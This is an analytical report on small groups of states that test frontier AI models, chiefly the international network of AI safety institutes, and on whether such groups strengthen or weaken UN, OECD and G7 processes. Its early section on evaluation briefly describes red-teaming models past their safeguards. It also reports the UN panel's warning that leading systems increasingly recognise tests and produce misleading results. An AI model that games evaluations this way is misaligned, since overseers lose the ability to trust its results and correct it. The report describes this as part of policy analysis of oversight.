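# Minilateral AI safety bodies within or beside wider international processes

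## What these bodies are and the wider processes around them

Minilateral AI safety bodies are small standing groups of states, or of AI developers, that test advanced AI systems together, agree on how to test them and share some of what they find. They exist because people in almost every country use frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, or are affected by others' use of them, yet very few governments can find out for themselves what the models can do. Only a handful of companies build these models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the United Nations set up to inform its members, wrote in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

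A minilateral body has few members, who chose one another, and works on a problem that affects many more states. It usually sits within or beside a larger forum, called a wider process, such as the work on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A wider process that is open to every state on formally equal terms is a universal process. The clearest case in AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in full for the first time in July 2026. Officials and researchers disagree about whether the small groups help the large ones or weaken them, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each body can do.

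### What testing a model takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For example, a health ministry might want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Testers build a copy of a hospital network on isolated machines and plant weaknesses in it. They give the model the software tools a human intruder would use and tell it to reach a particular patient file. Because a model rarely acts the same way twice, they repeat the attempt a hundred times and count the successes. Then they switch on the developer's safeguards, which should make the model refuse, and try to trick it into continuing, a practice cybersecurity specialists call red-teaming. The testers end up with two success rates, one with safeguards and one without, and a log of what the model did.

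The success rates are less precise than they look. A model that reaches the file in 30 runs out of 100 may have a true rate anywhere between about 21 and 40 per cent, so if one institute counts 25 successes and another counts 35, the gap may not reflect a real difference. More time, better tools or a reworded instruction would also change the count. The Scientific Panel also warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising a test and producing misleading results. Two teams can compare figures only if they agreed on most of the test conditions beforehand, which is the main technical reason for testers in different countries to work together. In 2024 Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found no consensus on what counts as red-teaming for AI, or even on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" one.

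A country's evaluation capacity consists of the staff, computing power, methods and access to models that such work requires. Computing power is the easiest of these to count. According to the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Those shares probably overstate how hard it is for other countries to evaluate models, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

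Access is harder to get. Anybody can test a released model through the service that customers use, but a government needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access to test a model before release or with its safeguards off.

Governments have placed this capacity in AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems. TIME reported that Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and that other countries followed. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). CAISI gets its access through agreements with individual companies. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft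 and xAI since May 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Membership of an international group does not by itself extend these agreements to anyone else.

### Created, linked or independent

A small body can relate to a wider process in one of three ways, the first being that the wider process created it. The UN's Scientific Panel is the nearest example in AI. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, founded the Panel, appointed its members and will decide whether it continues. The Panel is small but not minilateral, because its members are individual experts who did not choose one another. The General Assembly has not set up any small group of states to test models.

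Other bodies start independently and form a formal link later, as the Global Partnership on AI did when it partnered with the OECD in 2024.

Finally, a body can operate beside the wider process with no formal tie to it. Examples are the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links the AI safety institutes of ten members and is the most important minilateral body in the field.

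A small body's relation to the wider process determines who can ask it for anything. The General Assembly can hear from the Panel's co-chairs and give them its views up to twice a year. No UN organ has a similar power over the Network, whose members answer to their own governments.

### The Network

The Network originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the statement on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park. In one sentence, they declared a shared ambition "to develop an international network among key partners". Possible steps included sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations. Signatories would share information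 about models "as appropriate" and exchange evaluations "where appropriate", which let each government decide what was appropriate.

The network's members differ slightly from the signatories. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul, but *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, records that an American announcement that September left both out and included Kenya, which had not signed. Of the ten members, four are from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Australia), three from Europe (Britain, France and the European Union itself), two from North America (the United States and Canada) and one from Africa (Kenya). None is from Latin America. China is not a member either, although it attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the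 time.

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute, lists three areas of work: the risks of synthetic content (AI-made images, audio and text), the testing of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), and risk assessment for advanced systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on risk assessment, and findings from a first joint testing exercise. In a mission statement from the same week, preserved in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), members described their institutes and offices as "technical organisations". This description is mostly accurate, since the Network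 has no power to license a model or block a release. One member, the European Commission, does regulate frontier developers, but it does so under EU law and independently of the Network.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group, which had been called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The American institute had dropped the word "safety" from its own name about six months earlier, but the British government did not give a concession to Washington as a reason for the network doing the same. The list of members did not change.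 The British government stated no powers for the coordinator beyond helping to shape the common work.

### The wider processes

Four wider processes, none of which has a laboratory, come up repeatedly in arguments about the Network: the UN's Panel, the UN's Dialogue, the OECD's AI work, and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies launched in 2023.

| | Who belongs | What it may decide | Can it test models? |
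|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Its own methods and joint exercises | Yes, through its members' institutes |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The content of its reports, which may not prescribe policy | No; it reviews existing research |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states; companies, academics and civil society also take part | Nothing binding; its co-chairs write a summary | No |
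| OECD's AI work | The OECD's member states, with others joining particular projects | Recommendations without legal force, shared definitions, reporting formats | No; it collects policies and reports |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 states and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct for developers | No; developers report on themselves |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, set up both UN bodies: the Panel to gather evidence and the Dialogue to discuss it. It limits both to non-military AI. Member states adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025.

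The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. The resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The United States and China each have two. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The earlier consensus did not extend to the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the list, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates, by a recorded vote of 117 to two.

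The Panel has a narrow mandate. Its task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it depends on others to run tests. Its annual report must also be relevant to policy without prescribing any, a restriction that leaves more room for interpretation. The Panel's first thematic report dealt with AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. According to *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the Panel urged governments to put safeguards in place before science has explained in detail how accidents might happen.

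The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event, it "is not a negotiating forum", and its first full session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Its output is a summary that the two co-chairs write on their own authority. AI safety was one of four themes, and for governments perhaps not the leading one. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Its contribution to safety testing is therefore only a partial measure of a universal process like this one, because many of its members came for other reasons.

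In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the Dialogue's special value is its universality and political legitimacy, with every country present on formally equal terms. He also sees universality as its greatest difficulty, because it is hard to move so many countries beyond the lowest common denominator. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat larger job, because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page names the co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea. Korea belongs to the Network, so a Network member will help steer the universal process through that year.

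A third session of the Dialogue is uncertain. UN officials describe the Dialogue as a recurring annual mechanism, and the resolution calls for yearly meetings. But the resolution sets locations only for 2026 and 2027, and it leaves the future of both the Dialogue and the Panel to a review at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for one more meeting and that the Panel has three years.

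The OECD has worked on AI for longer and with less publicity. It adopted AI principles in 2019, maintains a common scheme for classifying AI incidents, and catalogues initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations in its OECD.AI Policy Navigator. This work helps governments use the same terms and formats, but they cannot use it to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

The Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency, produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers who choose to take part use a common form to describe how they identify and handle risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. "Wider" is a loose description of this process, since the G7 has fewer members than the Network, but the code also has support outside the G7. Countries such as Australia, Singapore and the Republic of Korea backed it in *The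 Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published. Political interest may be fading. Officials updated the reporting form in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues observe that the texts G7 leaders issued at their Évian summit the following month did not mention the process.

China, which is in neither the Network nor the G7, is building its own forum. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the same expert discussion said that none of the signatories were Western. Earlier that month, in Geneva, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities. It is too early to say whether either will test frontier models.

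The UN's leadership has begun to ask for things that the Network's members set out to do among themselves. At a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI in their own settings, according to *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM. The first three are close to the list the Seoul signatories drew up. He also wants a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The testers, however, still work in the national institutes.

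Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and co-led the Geneva session on safe AI. Just before the session, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposed linking the work of the Network's institutes with the Scientific Panel, so that a more global group would help define what testers measure and how. Resolution 79/325 provides no such link. The Panel's members can read what the institutes publish and may consult outside experts informally, but they have no right to see test results that an institute or the model's developer withholds.

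## The case that small groups strengthen the wider process

Most supporters of small groups think that a few states can do work that 193 states cannot, and that everyone else can use it afterwards. Few want to abolish the universal processes. Moisés Naím popularised this view in *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay in *Foreign Policy* magazine. He criticised "a flawed obsession with multilateralism" and urged governments to gather "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number and worked it out for each problem. It was about 20 for climate change, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75% of the world's greenhouse gases, and 21 for nuclear proliferation. He wrote that agreements among these few could become the foundation for more inclusive deals, and that any country willing to follow the rules should be free to join.

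The argument is that bargaining gets harder as more parties join, and that an agreement requiring every party's consent can go no further than the least willing party will accept. A few capable states can therefore work out methods sooner than a universal body could. Once those states have tried the methods, others can adopt them without repeating the work.

Naím's magic number is inexact. When he restated the idea for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he suggested the 10 largest polluters instead of 20. Robert Falkner of the London School of Economics reviewed plans for climate clubs in *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (2015) and found proposals ranging from two to twenty members. For frontier AI the number would be very small, since only a handful of companies build the models. Under Naím's rule, the group would have to include China, which isn't in the Network, and would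 hardly need Kenya, which is. The Network is closer to what Falkner calls a coalition of the willing, so Naím's reasoning doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Why numbers matter

The theory is older than Naím's essay. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), by the political scientist Miles Kahler, begins with the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945. They aimed for universal membership, and their entry requirements were low enough that weaker and poorer states could hope to join. But a large membership makes it harder to reach agreement and to find anyone willing to provide what the group needs.

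Falkner explains that with fewer parties, negotiators have fewer national interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to make. Behind closed doors, they are also less tempted to perform for audiences at home. The Network's ten members form 45 pairs, any of which might need a side deal, whereas the UN's 193 members form 18,528. Those figures exaggerate the difference because states in large negotiations form blocs, although each bloc must first settle its own position.

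The economist Mancur Olson, whose work Kahler cites, set out the problem of payment. Suppose a shared method for testing models would cost 8 to develop and would be worth 100 to a group of states, split equally. In a group of ten, each state's share is 10, so any one of them would gain even if it paid the whole cost. In a group of fifty, each share is only 2, so no state will pay alone. In general, a state will act alone only if its share of the benefit, V/n, is greater than the cost, c, where V is the total benefit and n is the number of states.

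This arithmetic doesn't quite fit AI testing. Kenya's use of a testing method takes nothing away from Canada, so adding states increases the total benefit without shrinking anybody's share. Kahler's notes cite John Chamberlin's critique of Olson, which relies on goods of this kind. States are still tempted to wait for somebody else to act, but one with enough staff and a strong enough interest can go first. Britain's institute could develop a test for its own purposes whether or not fifty other governments contributed.

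Another difficulty is consensus, which Kahler (*Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, 2026) blames for delay and deadlock, citing the failed Doha round of trade talks and the long negotiation of a treaty on pandemic preparedness. He says many governments still insist on large forums because they don't want to leave critical decisions to an oligarchy of powerful states.

Naím was too pessimistic when he called universal agreement a "fool's errand". Nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change six years after his essay, but the agreement let each state set its own target for cutting emissions. The UN General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, but the forum does not negotiate. Both cases fit the second step of the argument, which implies that there will be shallow agreements as well as failed ones.

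The best evidence that small groups do better comes from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, began with 23 countries. According to Falkner, its members completed five negotiating rounds in the first twenty years and cut tariffs quickly. He also describes the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. At the end, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, wrote a short political accord that the UN process later absorbed.

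Falkner doesn't think group size explains these results. The leaders at Copenhagen succeeded because they avoided the hardest issue, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions, and GATT's members succeeded because each stood to gain from freer trade. A small group whose members want incompatible things will get stuck just as a large one does. Small groups are fairly well placed to agree on how to run a test, because a government gives up little by counting a model's successes the same way as its neighbour. They are much less well placed to agree on how dangerous a model must be before somebody delays its release.

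### Admitting members in stages

Naím said that outsiders should be able to join later, but he did not say how a group should grow. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had taken up this question a decade earlier in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They observed that scholars had written a good deal about why states want to cooperate but knew less about the supply side, such as the standards for admission, the order in which states join and how quickly. They argued that a group that begins with the most willing states and admits the others gradually can end up with deeper rules than one that starts with everybody. A rule is deep if it requires states to do much that they would not have done anyway.

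In a hypothetical example, five states are discussing how many days of outside testing a developer must allow before it releases a model. They prefer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days respectively, and each dislikes an outcome more the further it is from its own preference. There is no rule at present, so the current requirement is zero days. If all five negotiate together and each has a veto, the first state will refuse anything above 20 days because it would rather have no rule, so the five can agree on at most 20 days.

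If the two keenest states instead start alone and settle on 45 days, they can offer membership to any state that accepts that figure. The state that prefers 30 days joins, since 45 is closer to its preference than zero. The states that prefer 10 and 20 days stay out, unless membership brings them something else they value, such as test results that members share only with one another. If they do join for that reason, they can't bring the figure down again, because any change now needs the founders' consent, just as a stricter rule needed their own consent in the first negotiation.

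The founders also gain bargaining power. In a negotiation among all five states, a reluctant state can hold out for a lower figure because failure would leave the others without an agreement. Once the founders have their own agreement, a state that holds out mostly hurts itself.

This reasoning rests on several assumptions, some of which AI testing only partly meets. One is that states differ only in how willing they are. Governments also differ about AI in other ways, as the priority they gave to capacity-building before the Geneva session showed. A state that mainly wants tests in its own languages has different priorities from the United States but is no less willing to test for cyberattacks. If it joins late, it will find deep rules on a subject it cares less about.

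The reasoning also assumes that all members follow the same rule. If members can take on different levels of commitment, as they can in the Network, the founders lose less by letting everyone in at the start, so the case for making states wait is weaker.

Founders must also control admission and keep their own commitments. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Sumaya Nur Adan, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo noted that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. Founders can also lose interest after an election. One of the most willing states that formed a group in 2024 may become a reluctant member, which then benefits from the veto.

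Finally, the group has to grow. An American press release called the ten members "initial", which Adan and colleagues took as a hint of expansion, but the Network had added no members by December 2025. The second stage hasn't happened, so the Network's experience can't confirm or refute the theory of staged admission.

### The AI versions of the argument

Just before the Network's first meeting, Adan and her co-authors wrote in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that ten members might already be too many for some tasks. Members differ in expertise and priorities, and cooperation that ignores these differences may settle at the lowest common denominator. They proposed working groups of the members best suited to each subject. Some groups would be permanent, and others would last only for a particular project, such as building one kind of evaluation.

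In effect, this is Naím's argument applied inside a minilateral body. The paper also applied it outside, suggesting that the Network provide technical expertise and faster procedures to the UN and other forums, and benefit in return from their legitimacy and inclusiveness. It advised against every country setting up an institute merely to join, which might waste resources, and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. It also favoured tiers of membership, so that more countries could take part without slowing down the core members.

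The proposed trade is plausible because each side lacks what the other has. The UN's Scientific Panel runs no tests, and the Network's ten members can't claim to speak for 193 states. But nobody has formally agreed to the trade. It could easily become one-sided, because the Panel can use published work from the institutes without endorsing the institutes themselves, and they can keep working without the UN's approval.

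*Safer together* (2024), an article that the non-profit The Future Society published on the OECD's AI policy site, set out more ambitious plans. Its central proposal for developers was mutual recognition, under which once one member's institute had tested a model, the others would give credit to the result instead of repeating the work. This would save developers money and let each institute specialise, so that one might concentrate on responding to incidents and another on technical tests. The article also acknowledged that institutes that depend on one another are very vulnerable if a political quarrel ends the cooperation.

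Although the paper supported the wider process, it recommended that the Network engage with the UN selectively and protect its own independence and technical focus. This advice implies that the Network helps the UN most by keeping some distance from it. According to the paper, having the UN or the OECD host the Network's secretariat would bring credibility and a way to reach countries without institutes. It would also lead to slower responses and less attention to frontier risks, as the host balanced the interests of many governments. The paper also recommended that the UN weigh the Network's contributions against those of other states, to avoid sidelining countries that have no institute.

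Under the plan, the Network could help the OECD monitor AI incidents and developers' compliance with the Hiroshima code of conduct. It could also contribute technical skill to a partnership on AI governance that the OECD and the UN were preparing. These suggestions were made before the Network had met, and they don't show that the work took place.

A newer proposal would put small coalitions inside the UN process. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that the Geneva session produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI governance initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Smaller coalitions could move ahead on shared priorities within this framework, which Chatham House expects would prevent gridlock and help broader multilateral progress.

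It describes two main kinds of coalition. Compute coalitions would pool computing power and expertise. One example it gives is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Regulatory coalitions would bring governments, researchers, companies and civil society together to agree on practical standards, for instance on detecting deepfakes or marking AI-made images. They could also agree on common evaluation methods, so that a developer in a poorer country could show that its product complies with several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each.

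At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a modest target, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Interoperability means that one government can use another's records and test results without translating them into its own system. Chatham House lists five things that would bring it about: shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, incident reporting that works across borders, and evaluation methods that work in several languages. A regulator in Seoul could then find a San José hospital's report that an AI system had given patients the wrong doses, see how serious the Costa Ricans thought the error was, and check whether the same system was in use in Korea.

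The think tank thinks governments can agree on these measures even when relations are bad, because the measures are technical and not overtly political. Governments probably can agree on terminology and document formats, and the OECD's common scheme for incidents gives them a starting point. Risk classifications are harder to agree on, because calling a system high-risk is partly a judgment about how much danger people should tolerate. Adan and colleagues had advised the Network not to address acceptable risk because it depends more on values than on evidence. A coalition could make two countries' categories comparable without making them the same, for example by publishing a table that matches one set to the other. This would fall short of a common standard but would be enough to meet Costa Rica's target.

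### From "can adopt" to "will adopt"

All these proposals depend on outsiders adopting what insiders produce. Naím wrote that the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, could strike a trade deal and let any other country join. "Presumably, many would," he added, but he offered no evidence, and the G20 never made the deal. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply on a legal blog, criticized Naím and others for having "all but ignored" questions of norms and legality. Those questions matter here because an agreement binds only the states that accept it, so outsiders have to want it.

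Falkner gives the best account of when small groups strengthen the wider process. GATT grew from 23 founders into an organisation with 161 members by April 2015, because members got lower tariffs and a way to settle disputes, and non-members did not. Climate clubs lack this attraction. If a few countries cut their emissions, every country benefits from the more stable climate, including those that did nothing. A club can offer its members something extra, such as cheap technology, or punish outsiders with tariffs, but Falkner doubts that either would win over a large, reluctant emitter. When the European Union tried to include international airlines in its carbon market, the United States, China and India fought the plan instead of joining it.

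AI evaluation falls between trade and climate, depending on what outsiders are supposed to adopt. A published testing method is free to everyone, so it gives nobody a reason to join the club that wrote it. But a government that uses the method learns something about the models its citizens use. Common terms and reporting formats become more useful to each government as more governments use them, so outsiders with the staff to adopt them have a stronger selfish reason to do so.

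Accepting another country's test result instead of one's own requires more trust, especially if the testers can't publish everything they found. Acting on the result is harder still, because a government that blocks a model or makes its developer delay it loses business and annoys users, while other countries get some of the added safety. Cutting emissions poses a similar problem, and the history of GATT gives little reason to expect outsiders to act on test results just because a small group did so first.

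One reply, from Naím, is that the faults of small groups "pale in comparison with the stalemate" in large ones. On this view, the members will have achieved something even if few outsiders follow. This is a fair point about treaties that would otherwise never exist, but it has less force for the UN's AI bodies, which began work too recently to have reached a stalemate.

Another reply is to design agreements that outsiders will want to join. The economist Danny Quah argues in *Multilateralism Can Survive the Loss of Consensus* (2025) that goodwill and leadership by large states are not enough, and that cooperation lasts only if every country visibly gains from it. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that Kahler cites, is evidence that small agreements can meet this condition. Its members kept it going without the United States or China, and it now has seven applicants, including China. But applicants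 to a trade pact want access to its members' markets, and an AI coalition would need to offer something comparable, such as training, computing time or certificates that other countries accept. The common evaluation methods in Chatham House's proposal are an attempt to provide such certificates.

Falkner offers the most careful reply. He argues that coalitions of the willing can lower costs for their own members, set up ways to check compliance, and later become building blocks of a larger system, all without first persuading reluctant states. He adds that leaving those states out also limits what a coalition can achieve, because they may include the largest emitters. The same problem arises in AI, where the United States and China have the most influence over frontier developers. Chatham House concedes that the Dialogue of Dialogues could not bind either country and expects it to work best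 among others. A coalition of those other countries could complete every item on its list by 2027 and still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased American or Chinese model.

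## The case that small groups weaken the wider process

Critics argue that small groups weaken the wider process, which supporters mostly assume will carry on as before. A government that can get what it wants in a group of ten has less reason to push for it in a group of 193. A small group could therefore do good work and still leave most countries worse off by weakening the forum where they have a say.

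Critics describe four ways small groups might weaken the wider process. Capable states move their staff and attention to the small group. Overlapping bodies let governments pick whichever suits them. A few states settle the rules before the others have a voice. The wider body also loses the members who would have pressed it to do more. Most of the theory comes from two works that predate the AI debate. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that splitting international law among many narrow bodies serves powerful states. In *The New "New Multilateralism"*, Stewart Patrick (2015) thinks the spread of small, informal groups is good on balance, but that governments underrate its drawbacks.

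### What there is to lose

The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, made the UN's case for universality in a summary released on 8 September 2026. They saw convergence emerging on four points: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gain access to it; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI; human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of a system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. On the last point, they argued that the UN's universal membership makes it "a distinctive convening platform". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the text.

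Other UN officials had been blunter in July. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In its launch statement, published in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN complained that countries with advanced AI sectors had designed most of the existing frameworks, while those most exposed to the consequences had the least say.

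The Dialogue brought in people who are seldom heard in smaller forums. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They also see the choice of co-chairs as an effort to make the process less centred on the usual Western countries.

None of this is a UN verdict against small groups. The co-chairs asked for more coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, describes the Dialogue as a place to compare and contest the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others, not as their replacement. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, went further. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Beyza Binnur Donmez, 2026) reports that she said in Geneva that governments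 need not wait for all 193 members to agree on a framework, and that countries acting together can shape AI governance before one exists. Critics of small groups therefore can't rely on the UN's authority and have to show that these groups do weaken the wider process.

### Staff and attention

The people who could explain a test result to 193 delegations mostly work for a few institutes and companies. If they spend their spare time on joint exercises with one another, UN meetings will have diplomats but no testers. Patrick worries more generally that governments will neglect formal organisations whose legitimacy, resources and technical capacity the world needs in the long run and can't easily replace. Those organisations usually have their own professional staff, who keep working when a member loses interest, whereas an informal group has to borrow staff from its members.

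Patrick gives the example of the G20, which leaders made the world's main economic forum in 2009. The United States grew disillusioned with it because its diverse membership tended to produce weak agreements, and turned back to the smaller G7. Weak results like these can drive away able members, which weakens the results further.

In AI, the most obvious possible example is the United States, which belongs to the Network and was absent from the Dialogue in Geneva, but its membership probably didn't cause its absence. If belonging to the Network drew governments away from the UN, other members should have stayed away too. Yet Japan, Australia and the European Union all made statements at the Dialogue, and the Republic of Korea will co-chair the next one. Aneja and Gupta, who record the American absence, call it an important political signal but don't blame the Network.

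The Network probably diverts few staff from the Dialogue as well, because the Dialogue has no technical work for testers, but that could change. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a framework agreement with annexes for governments to negotiate. The agreement would include shared scientific capacity and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Drafting it would require the same specialists who now write methods for the Network, and their governments would have to decide which job came first.

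Competition might instead improve the wider body. Patrick mentions the legal scholar Ruth Wedgwood, who thought it was time to give the UN some competition. He also credits the G20 with reviving the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank between 2008 and 2010, and attributes this partly to the close overlap between the G20's members and the countries on their executive boards. The same states were, in effect, giving instructions and carrying them out. The Network's ten members have no comparable control over the General Assembly.

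### Choosing the friendlier forum

Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping international bodies, the one most likely to give the result one wants. Benvenisti and Downs point out that a powerful state can benefit just by threatening to move to a more sympathetic body. A weak state can't make the same threat, because the other states would carry on without it.

In AI, this is most likely to happen with incident reports, in which one party notifies others that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. The Network's founders, the OECD and the UN Secretary-General have all taken up the subject, and Tanner and colleagues note that it also came up at the G7's Évian summit. A government that preferred to disclose little could join whichever scheme defined "serious" most narrowly, then tell the others that it already reported elsewhere.

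Patrick adds that the habit of picking and choosing among institutions spreads from one country to others. The United States had long done this, but in 2015 it tried and failed to keep Britain, Germany, France and Italy out of the new China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which all four joined as founders. China's new AI organisation and the Chinese academy's invitation to pool evaluation capabilities may give governments a similar choice. If two camps test AI systems by different methods, a developer can advertise whichever result is more favourable.

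Some lawyers think the fear of fragmentation is out of date. Anne Peters (2017) proposed to "bury the f-word" and study the techniques that courts, tribunals and others have developed for coordinating overlapping areas of law. Her argument is less reassuring for AI testing, which has no tribunal and hardly any binding rules to reconcile. The lack of overlap is a better reason not to worry. Forum shopping requires two bodies that do the same job, and the UN runs no tests that anyone could avoid by going to the Network.

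Benvenisti and Downs also make a stronger claim, that the fragmentation is partly deliberate. They attribute four strategies to powerful states, above all the United States:

- making many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones;
- negotiating at one-off or infrequent meetings;
- denying international officials and judges any real independence;
- moving to another body when the first becomes too responsive to weaker states.

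Parts of this list fit AI well. The Network has a narrow technical purpose, and its founders launched the idea at a summit. The universal process also fits, since the Dialogue meets once a year and cannot make decisions. The motive is harder to establish. Leaders signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, fifteen months before the General Assembly created the Dialogue, so avoiding the Dialogue can hardly have been their motive. Benvenisti and Downs similarly concede that governments built narrow institutions in the 1940s largely because problems came up one at a time and each needed its own experts. They object to powerful states later keeping those institutions narrow.

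### Rules that most states had no part in making

The third mechanism is that early choices become hard to change, even when the founders have no bad intentions. Suppose ten institutes agree on a way to test models. They write the software, train their staff and collect a year of results, and developers adapt their own procedures to match. A state that joins in the third year with a better idea has to persuade everyone to redo the work. Supporters of staged admission count it as an advantage that the founders' rules survive enlargement, but for latecomers this is the problem. Downs co-wrote the main argument for staged admission nine years before he and Benvenisti wrote *The Empire's New Clothes*.

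Patrick's example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States and a few like-minded countries launched in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Any country could take part if it endorsed the norms and priorities the founders had already set. A later piece by Benvenisti and Downs, *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* (2014), borrows a comparison from the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to that of people upgrading their computer's operating system. People can refuse the upgrade, but their computers then work less and less well with everyone else's.

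Many states would be latecomers. According to an automatic UN transcript, a speaker in Geneva cited a preliminary scientific assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. That is about 61 per cent of the UN's members. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Michal Natorski, 2025) likewise finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant frameworks.

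It matters who writes a test, because different authors would test different things. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked for evaluations in local conditions, and for minimum levels of performance across different groups of people before hospitals, courts or welfare offices rely on a system. They also said that today's "gold standard" datasets largely leave out the Global South. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital network would look much the same in Nairobi and London, but an institute that works in English might never think to test whether the model's safeguards hold when somebody writes in Swahili.

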